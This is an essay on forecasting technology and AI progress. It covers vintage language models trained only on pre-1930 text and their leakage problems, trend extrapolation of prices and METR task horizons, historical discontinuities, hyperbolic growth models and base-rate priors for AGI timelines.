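The best of these models fails the strict standard on about two thirds of the well-known events before its cutoff. A reasonably educated person in 1930 might not have done much better on two centuries of dates, but could have reasoned about the present. The models are also weak at reasoning. On a set of harder school science questions, where guessing gets about 25 per cent, the base models of GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and talkie scored 23.9, 27.9 and 35.6 per cent.

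Talkie can answer requests for predictions in plain language, but its answers are not much use. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks ...* reports its predictions for the present, including that Europe will have a billion inhabitants and that steamships will link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the steamship prediction was out of date at the model's cutoff. It probably echoes much older books, because a model trained on everything up to 1930 blends text from many decades and doesn't represent the view of someone living in 1930. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, Duvenaud thinks talkie can't work out its cutoff date, which makes any question about "the next ten years" ambiguous.

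The answers also change from one attempt to the next. When asked about a second world war, talkie answered that none was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it added warnings about tensions in Europe. Another user got a prediction of a world war in 1936, which would look like remarkable foresight if quoted without the rest of the answer, which predicted that the sun would stop shining by 1999.

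Talkie compares better with other models when it is scored on the probabilities it assigns to answers than when it has to write them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions about English-language writing between 1831 and 1930, such as how a particular kind of author would have completed a passage. It compares the probability a model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie had the best score of the open models tested, ahead of a much larger modern one. But when the models wrote answers, the vintage models were not competitive with commercial systems. The test measures knowledge of the period, not of its future, but it suggests that researchers should use the probabilities models assign and largely ignore the answers they write.

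Larger models may help. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could eventually train one similar to the original ChatGPT on over a trillion tokens of old text. The GPT-3-level model does not seem to have been released by early October 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

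### Temporal leakage

The case for vintage models depends on preventing temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff year enters a model's training data. This can happen in many ways, such as when a library lists the wrong date for a book or an editor adds an introduction decades later. Levine and colleagues also found that modern systems for turning scanned pages into text tend to insert modern facts. They therefore used older software, which makes so many errors that a model learns only about 30 per cent as efficiently from its uncleaned output as from human transcriptions.

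Talkie's developers filtered its corpus for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could still describe Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its answer that no second world war was coming is doubly unhelpful because its training included traces of that war and the answer gave no sign of them.

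Luo and colleagues traced one leak to the way libraries catalogue series. An early version of TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cutoff, correctly explained the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalogue dated the series by its first year, so volumes from two centuries later passed the filter.

A model can fail to recall things that were in its training data, so the low figures for later events in the table may understate leakage. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, even on the relaxed standard. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the 0.6 per cent that Luo and colleagues detected implies that about 3 per cent leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents and so be harder to recall. Leakage will also matter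 more as models grow, since larger models retain more of their training data.

Even if the corpus is clean, modern influence can enter when a model is trained to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first exercises from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

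Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by restricting the answers in TypewriterLM's training to words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a few common function words. Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked them. Researchers could skip conversational training, but the base model is bad at answering questions. Talkie's strict recall was 2.9 per cent before this training and 34.5 per cent after it.

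### Could a model of 1911 discover relativity?

A more ambitious test is to have the model make the discovery itself. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In one detailed proposal for such an "Einstein test", a committee of experts chooses a breakthrough without telling the model's developers which one. The committee gives the model everything known before the breakthrough and describes the problems that puzzled scientists at the time. The model can request experiments that people could have carried out in that period. It passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

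The person describing the problem could easily give the answer away. In 1905 nobody knew which of many puzzles about light and motion would lead to a new theory, so selecting the right ones is a large hint. The proposal's designers recognise this danger.

Michael Hla has built small models for this kind of experiment. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes four stages: training on general text from before 1900, further training on physics texts of the period, training to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, which rewards the model for good answers. It also discloses that the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900, which is why Hla made a stricter version. A related model, GPT-1905, has a cutoff better suited to special relativity. The *GPT-1905* model card, by mhla, describes training on about 40 billion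 tokens that cover Lorentz's work on electrons and Planck's early work but not Einstein's theory.

No vintage model appears to have passed the Einstein test. It would be very surprising if a model as small as GPT-1900 passed without help, since its base model does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. If a model produces something that sounds like relativity, researchers should first check whether the idea came from the wording of the problem or the rewards used in training.

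The closest thing to a success so far is much more modest. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, then gave them new problems, and the models solved a few. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to an example, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Larger models did better, but performance improved slowly with size.

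A pass on the Einstein test would still be interesting for the history of invention, because it would show that the written record of 1911 contained enough to reach general relativity. That is close to what Ogburn and Thomas believed about inventions in general. A failure would show very little, because the model might just not be capable enough. The test measures discovery more than forecasting, since most useful forecasts only need to identify what will be possible and roughly when.

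### Recognising what will matter

Forecasting effects also requires knowing which developments will turn out to be important. *Predicting History* (Risi, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with machine learning, though not with vintage language models. It used large digitised archives to see whether models could pick out the documents that people would later consider historically significant. The models found some of these documents, but they missed many others and flagged many that proved unimportant. Both kinds of error became more common as the number of documents grew.

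The task is difficult partly because important documents are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 documents will matter, and a model correctly flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 5,075 documents, of which fewer than 2 per cent matter. Anyone acting on those flags in advance would waste nearly all of their effort.

Risi and colleagues conclude that historical significance is extremely difficult to predict. Their models were much simpler than today's language models, and a stronger model might do better, but their result is still a reason to interpret surprisal cautiously. A model could assign a fairly high probability to a January 1939 report that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, because it resembled other scientific news. That would not show whether the model could predict the discovery's consequences.

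### A better experiment

Researchers could measure foresight more directly by asking vintage models questions with dates and clear answers. They would need to cover possibility, timing and effects separately, since people have been better at some of these than at others. For a model with a cutoff of 1930, the questions might include the following:

- Will anyone travel to the Moon and return before 1980? (Yes.)
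- Will aeroplanes carry paying passengers across the Atlantic on a regular timetable before 1940? (Yes, from 1939.)
- Will Americans send less mail in 1960 than in 1930, now that they have telephones? (No.)

The questions should come from a random sample of predictions printed before 1931, so that failed predictions are as likely to be included as successful ones. This sample would still omit anything nobody thought of at the time, such as the splitting of uranium. A second set of questions could describe real later events in the language of 1930 and pair them with equally detailed events that did not happen.

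Researchers can then calculate the forecast from the base model's probabilities. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 as the next word and "no" a probability of 0.01, the forecast is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01), or 75 per cent. Researchers would average this over several wordings, including reversed ones, because a model may give "yes" a higher probability regardless of the question. They could score the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. If 40 per cent of the printed predictions came true, someone who gave each a 40 per cent chance would score 0.24. A model would have to score lower than that to show foresight.

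Researchers also need to check for leakage, which they could do by adding questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, such as which horse would win the 1950 Derby. If a model does better than chance on these, its training data includes later text, and its other answers are suspect.

The most informative step would be to repeat the test on models of several sizes trained on the same text. Kocur compared three models this way, from 47 million to 349 million parameters, but he measured language rather than forecasts. If larger models kept improving on questions about what is possible but not on questions about effects, that would be evidence that the old text contains clues to what is possible but few clues to effects. If they improved on neither, they might still be too weak to find the clues.

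Varying the cutoff would also help. Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask the 1913 and 1946 versions the same question about 1950. If the later version did no better, the test would probably be measuring something other than knowledge of the world.

Even a good result would set only a lower limit on what people could have foreseen, because engineers in 1930 knew things that they never wrote down or that no library has scanned. Many answers would also depend on the same few events. A model that assigned a low probability to a second world war would probably also misjudge the dates of jet aircraft, mass-produced penicillin and nuclear power, so 500 questions would provide far fewer than 500 independent tests.

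## How far can past trends be extended?

Old prices are a better test of forecasting than old books because there is little risk that later information has leaked into the forecast. A researcher can hide every figure after 1980, forecast the 1990s from the rest and check the result. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* to measure how quickly errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead.

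Farmer and Lafond started from Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies also improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually more slowly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, prices fell by about 39 per cent a year for transistors, 10 per cent for solar panels and 2 per cent for milk.

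### Forecasting the price of a solar panel

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Someone who draws a straight trend line through past prices assumes that an unusually high price will soon return to the line. In a random walk, a shock's effect is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the latest price.

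If the shocks in different years are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast is

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) accounts for having to estimate *K* as well.

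For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. Suppose a panel costs $1 today. Five years ahead, the last bracket is 5 + 25/33, or about 5.8, and twenty years ahead it is 20 + 400/33, or about 32. The table gives the resulting forecasts and includes a correction by Farmer and Lafond. Price changes tend to run in the same direction for several years, and the correction accounts for the uncertainty this adds to long forecasts.

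| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.61 | $0.14 |
| Typical error in the logarithm, independent shocks | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Typical error in the logarithm, corrected | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| 95 per cent range, corrected | $0.24 to $1.56 | $0.01 to $1.36 |
| Chance that the price is above $1, corrected | 14% | 4% |

A long trend can be good evidence about the direction of change even when it says little about the amount. The top of the 20-year range for panel prices is about a hundred times the bottom, so the forecast is almost useless to someone who needs to know the price. Yet the forecaster can be more confident that the price will fall over twenty years than over five, because the downward drift has longer to outweigh the shocks.

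To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but without the correction, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the price records were long enough to check this.

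An important weakness of the test is that Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies with hindsight. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1960 would not have had that record and could easily have expected nuclear power to get cheaper like other new technologies. The reported errors leave out that kind of mistake.

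Knowing more about the cause of a trend doesn't necessarily improve forecasts much. Wright's law relates cost to the total quantity ever produced instead of to time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time and finds Wright's only slightly better. When one forecast is badly wrong, the other is usually wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

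### Sudden jumps

A trend can also break when an invention jumps far ahead of it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, looked for such discontinuities in the history of technology and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has made 100 years' progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

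*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused large, robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

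Of the 38 trends in the study, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper bound on the share of all technologies that have one, because they did not choose the trends at random. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and for which they could find data.

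The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without discontinuities in mind. He judged that 12 had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about 4 of those, or 8 per cent of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. His sample is fairer, but he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgment. He also suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

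Whether an invention counts as a jump depends on the measure. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. So a forecaster might correctly predict a jump in a technology but wrongly predict a jump in its effects.

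Some jumps are predictable. Aeroplanes improved gradually for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop. The first one with enough range, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped. Grace argues that people could similarly have foreseen the jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957 by comparing the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes. Forecasters could not have predicted either jump from the Atlantic speed record alone.

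Two of the 38 trends concerned AI: the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest around 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. This offers only limited reassurance to anyone worried about sudden progress in AI, because on a fast trend even an enormous jump can amount to less than ten years of progress. If a quantity doubles every six and a half months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 400,000. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter estimates that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, with 10,000 times the budget of the projects of the day, would have been less than four years ahead of the trend.

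### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI that doubles this fast comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives a system tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. It measures difficulty in human hours, not how long the system runs, which is usually much shorter.

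METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196.5 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in early 2028 at the slowest of these rates and in early 2027 at the fastest. The horizon would reach a working year in early 2030 at the slowest rate and in late 2027 at the fastest.

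It is hard to know which start date to use. Recent data are more relevant if something about AI development changed in 2024, but a trend over a short period is also more likely to reflect luck. *METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of their computing budgets. That may be right, but it relies on an inside view about what caused the trend, which the data can't establish.

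Farmer and Lafond's formula estimates how much a short record increases forecast error. METR's trend begins in 2019, so in early 2026 it had about six yearly changes, compared with 33 for solar panels. If the yearly shocks are the same size, a five-year forecast based on six changes has a typical error about 60 per cent larger than one based on 33. The shocks are probably larger for AI, since Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. Their formula is for prices, so this is only a rough guide to AI.

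METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It has about 230, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR has timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Beyond that point, these tasks could not clearly show whether progress had slowed down or sped up.

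Small choices in the analysis can greatly change a model's measured time horizon when the model is near the ceiling of what the tasks can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake, since corrected, that had raised recent models' horizons by as much as a quarter. It also reports that leaving out the tasks METR has published, about 15 per cent of the total, cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of this drop comes from excluding a few AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

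Such errors matter less than they seem to for forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon. A 40 per cent cut in the horizon is about three quarters of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it delays every forecast date by only about three months. The shape of the curve matters much more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the newer data and finds they match it about equally well. One levels off and almost never reaches a horizon of a month. Two others bend upwards even on METR's logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

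One of METR's researchers replied that the alternatives would probably fit worse if the data went back to 2019. When the post's author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to use the exponential as a default, but it doesn't rule out the gentler curves in the post.

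Even a perfectly measured trend would be of little use for predicting AI's effects. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It also cautions that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over.

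AI could therefore improve smoothly on METR's tasks but transform a job suddenly once it is reliable enough to work without supervision, much as aeroplanes suddenly became useful for crossing the Atlantic. It could also reach a time horizon of a month and barely change many jobs. Forecasters can't tell which to expect from METR's graph alone.

### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

The forecasts so far have extended something that people could already measure. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, for which there is no trend to extend. He accepts that extrapolation is often the best way to forecast progress on tasks that AI already does passably.

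Later systems have made several past descriptions of AI outdated. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, shortly before systems that learned from examples made this untrue. Other economists then described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but not the chatbots and image generators that followed. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's main abilities that did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

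Erdil makes the same criticism of Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the share of tasks that language models can affect, about 20 per cent measured by wages, and assumes that automation will be worth the cost for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With a cost saving of about 15 per cent on each, the total gain is less than 1 per cent. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model, but not for whatever AI becomes in ten years. If AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks instead of 20, the same arithmetic would triple the gain.

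His objection to treating today's list of abilities as fixed is convincing, but his alternative is less so. He suggests starting from the human brain, which shows how much computing power and data are enough for a task, and then asking how much computing power it might take to discover an equally good learning method. He puts this between what researchers have already used and a limit based on the whole of evolution, and treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely. This gives about a 20 per cent chance of finding the method by 2030, which he halves in case the model is wrong.

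The answer depends heavily on the assumption about tenfold steps, which reflects ignorance more than knowledge. Moravec also reasoned from the brain's computing power, and he predicted human-level AI by 2010. Still, a forecaster who extends only existing measurements is also assuming something, that unmeasured abilities will not matter much.

### Growth that becomes infinite

Some forecasters look at the whole economy so that they don't have to choose between particular abilities. They argue that if growth has sped up throughout history, it may speed up again, whichever technology causes it.

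Henry Adams's law of acceleration was an early attempt to extend a past trend. Coal output doubled at regular intervals, but a quantity that keeps doubling at the same pace never becomes infinite, so this trend could not give him a date for the limit of human thought. In a 1909 essay he instead divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The "mechanical" phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The next would last about 17 years and the one after that about 4, so thought would reach the limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025, the later date that Fisher and Severini quote.

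Adams's calculation failed, and it also has a basic flaw, because the dates it produced depend partly on his choice of unit. He counted in years, and the square root of 300 is about 17, which gives 17 years. If he had counted in months, 300 years would be 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or 5 years.

A sounder way to get a date is to assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size already reached, so that the fitted curve becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the economy now grows at a rate *g*, and that its growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. The date follows in three steps:

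1. Call the growth rate at any moment *r*. When output rises by 1 per cent, *r* rises by *b* per cent. Output grows at rate *r*, so *r* itself grows at rate *b* × *r*.
2. If *r* grows at rate *b* × *r*, then 1/*r* shrinks by (1/*r*) × *b* × *r* each year, which is just *b*. It therefore falls by the same amount every year.
3. It starts at 1/*g* and falls by *b* a year, so it reaches zero after 1/(*bg*) years. When 1/*r* is zero, the growth rate is infinite, and so is output.

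If growth starts at 3 per cent a year and *b* = 0.5, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03) years, or about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8 and the next 9.8. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. At a steady 3 per cent, output would grow only about sevenfold in that time.

The projected date of infinite output is sensitive to both numbers. If *b* is 0.25, the date is 133 years away, and if *b* is zero, it never comes. Infinite output is impossible, so the assumption must have failed by that date.

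The economist Michael Kremer offered a reasonable explanation in 1993 for why growth might behave like this. He argued that a larger population has more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. For most of history, better technology also meant more food, and more food meant more people. Population growth therefore improved technology, which increased the population further.

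David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, built a version of the model with random shocks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without shocks, the model is a smooth hyperbola, and an event like the Black Death counts only as an error in its fit. In Roodman's version, a shock that makes the economy larger also makes it grow faster afterward. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found an exponent of about 0.55. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047.

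Roodman did not believe this would literally happen. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, and thought it might surge or collapse. His date also conflicts with recent growth. By the formula above, an economy 28 years from the limit with *b* = 0.55 should be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year, but in 2019, when his data ended, the world economy was growing by about 3 per cent. The conflict arose because the fit to twelve thousand years of history outweighed the evidence of the last few decades.

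### A curve or a series of steps?

Robin Hanson, an economist who later debated Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance, had described the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In his account, the human economy grows at a steady rate for a long period and then shifts to a much faster one. It doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

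The shift to farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and the shift to industry sped it up about 67-fold. Another shift of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also estimated that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode. World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so if the pattern holds, a new mode could begin within the next few decades.

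Hanson rightly called the evidence weak. The pattern rests on two transitions, too few to show how much such transitions usually vary. The growth figures also don't identify what would cause the next one. But his account has an advantage over a smooth hyperbola, because it explains how growth could stay fairly steady for a long time and then speed up.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned the data behind both accounts in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists usually estimate it by guessing the population and assuming that people had little more than they needed to survive. The US Census Bureau's collection of published estimates puts the world's population at 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and 5 to 20 million in 5000 BC. On those figures, the population could have halved over those five thousand years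 or grown twentyfold.

Such data can't show whether early growth was accelerating. The figures also look more precise than they are, because graphs usually show a single point for each date. Later scholars often reuse the same older guesses, so agreement between two data sets may not be independent confirmation.

Garfinkel also doubts the choice of curve. Growth was clearly much faster after the industrial revolution than before it, and almost any curve that bends upwards will fit this. The disagreement is over whether growth had already been accelerating steadily for thousands of years, as a hyperbola implies. If it had, the industrial revolution was part of a long process that might continue. If growth under farming was slow, with no clear trend, the industrial revolution was a single large change with its own causes, and extending the curve makes little sense. Garfinkel thinks the record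 before about 1500 is too poor to favour the hyperbola, which seems right. His argument weakens the historical case for explosive growth, but doesn't show that AI could not cause it.

### The slowdown since 1960

The recent data are much better, and they do not fit the hyperbola. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent in recent years, although the economy is now several times larger. In 1965, with growth of 5 per cent and *b* = 0.5, the formula would have predicted infinite output in 2005. The same calculation now gives a date in the 2090s.

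The usual explanation for the slowdown is that people had smaller families as they became richer and better educated, so technology no longer raised population as it had in Kremer's account. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. This fall directly accounts for a little over half of the slowdown, and may account for more because a population that grows more slowly adds potential inventors more slowly.

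The number of researchers, however, has grown much faster than the population without bringing back the growth of the 1960s. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A trend can look smooth because people put more and more effort into sustaining it, and a forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that their effort will keep growing.

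Population is a good test of a hyperbolic forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. For 2000 it gave 6.9 billion people, only about 12 per cent more than the actual 6.1 billion. By 2020 it gave almost 27 billion, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

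The growth rate revealed the forecast's failure much earlier than the totals did. In 2000, the population was still fairly close to the forecast total, but it was growing by about 1.3 per cent a year, and staying on the curve required 3.7 per cent. The totals were close only because the population had grown faster than the curve required in the decades after 1960.

Grace found another example in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships, which followed something close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. It lost money as a passenger ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

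These examples show that a hyperbola can fit well until quite close to the date when it becomes infinite, and then fail completely. They don't rule out growth accelerating again. If AI systems could do all the work of researchers, companies could spend extra income on more computers to run them, and so produce more ideas without waiting for the population to grow. That would restore the process Kremer described, and growth might speed up until something else limited it, such as energy or the time experiments take. Whether AI can do this depends on how fully it can replace human researchers, which we can't learn from the history of economic growth.

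## What do base rates say about when AGI will arrive?

A forecaster who has no trend that leads to AGI can still ask how often ambitious research succeeds and how long it takes. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses such base rates to calculate what chance an imaginary person, isolated since 1956, should give AGI in the coming years. This person has received only annual reports on how much effort people are putting into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

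### Counting years of failure

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If you know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days, the probability is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after you add one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record. Without these additions, the share would be 100 per cent after only three sunrises, which is too little evidence to be certain of a fourth.

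Applied to AI, the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. That is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson's remedy is to add many more imaginary failures, in four steps:

1. Choose a start date, before which failure tells you little because nobody was seriously trying. Davidson mainly uses 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field.
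2. Define a trial. In the simplest version, each calendar year of research is one trial.
3. Choose the first-trial probability *p*, the chance that the first year succeeds. If *p* is 1/300, the record begins with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures.
4. Add a real failure for every year without AGI. After *n* of them, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(1/*p* + *n*).

After *n* failed trials, the chance of success within the next *m* is

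*m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

By 2026 there have been 70 years of failure to build AGI. If *p* is 1/300, the chance of failing again next year is 369/370, the year after that 370/371, and so on up to 378/379 in the tenth year. Multiplied together, these cancel to 369/379, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. If *p* is 1/100, that chance is 10/179, or about 5.6 per cent.

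Seventy years of failure have little effect on these figures. If *p* starts at 1/300, the yearly chance falls only to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from the first few decades. Anyone who uses this method and gives AGI less than a 1 per cent chance in the next ten years must have started with a *p* below about 1/900, which amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries.

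The start date matters little for the same reason. With *p* = 1/300, Davidson estimates the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at 4.2 per cent if the count starts in 1956, 4.8 per cent if it starts in 2000 and 2.3 per cent if it starts in 1650.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*.

| Reference class | What he inferred about *p* | How informative he found it |
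|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that would transform society and that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

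For the first class he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. On a cautious reading, he gives a field only a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, to allow for the failures missing from that list. By the formula, that corresponds to a *p* of 1/300.

The second class is a check on the method. Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies at once, and if each had a high *p*, we would expect a new transformation every few years. For the third class, Davidson assumed that only two developments in history had been transformative enough to count.

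The mathematical conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts measured how long they took to resolve and did not select them for difficulty. But proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI, and the most relevant class has only a short list of successes.

Davidson settled on 1/300 for *p*, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably choose a value at least three times higher or lower. A threefold change in *p* is enough to double the ten-year estimate or cut it by more than half, so the result depends mostly on a judgment about which past projects AGI resembles.

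### Counting effort instead of years

Far more AI research gets done in a year when a hundred thousand people work on it than in a year when a hundred do, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

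He assumed that the calendar-year version suits a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11 per cent, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. With *p* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. The same adjustment raises the ten-year figure for 2026 from 2.6 to about 5 per cent. This figure less than doubles because the past years without AGI also count for more.

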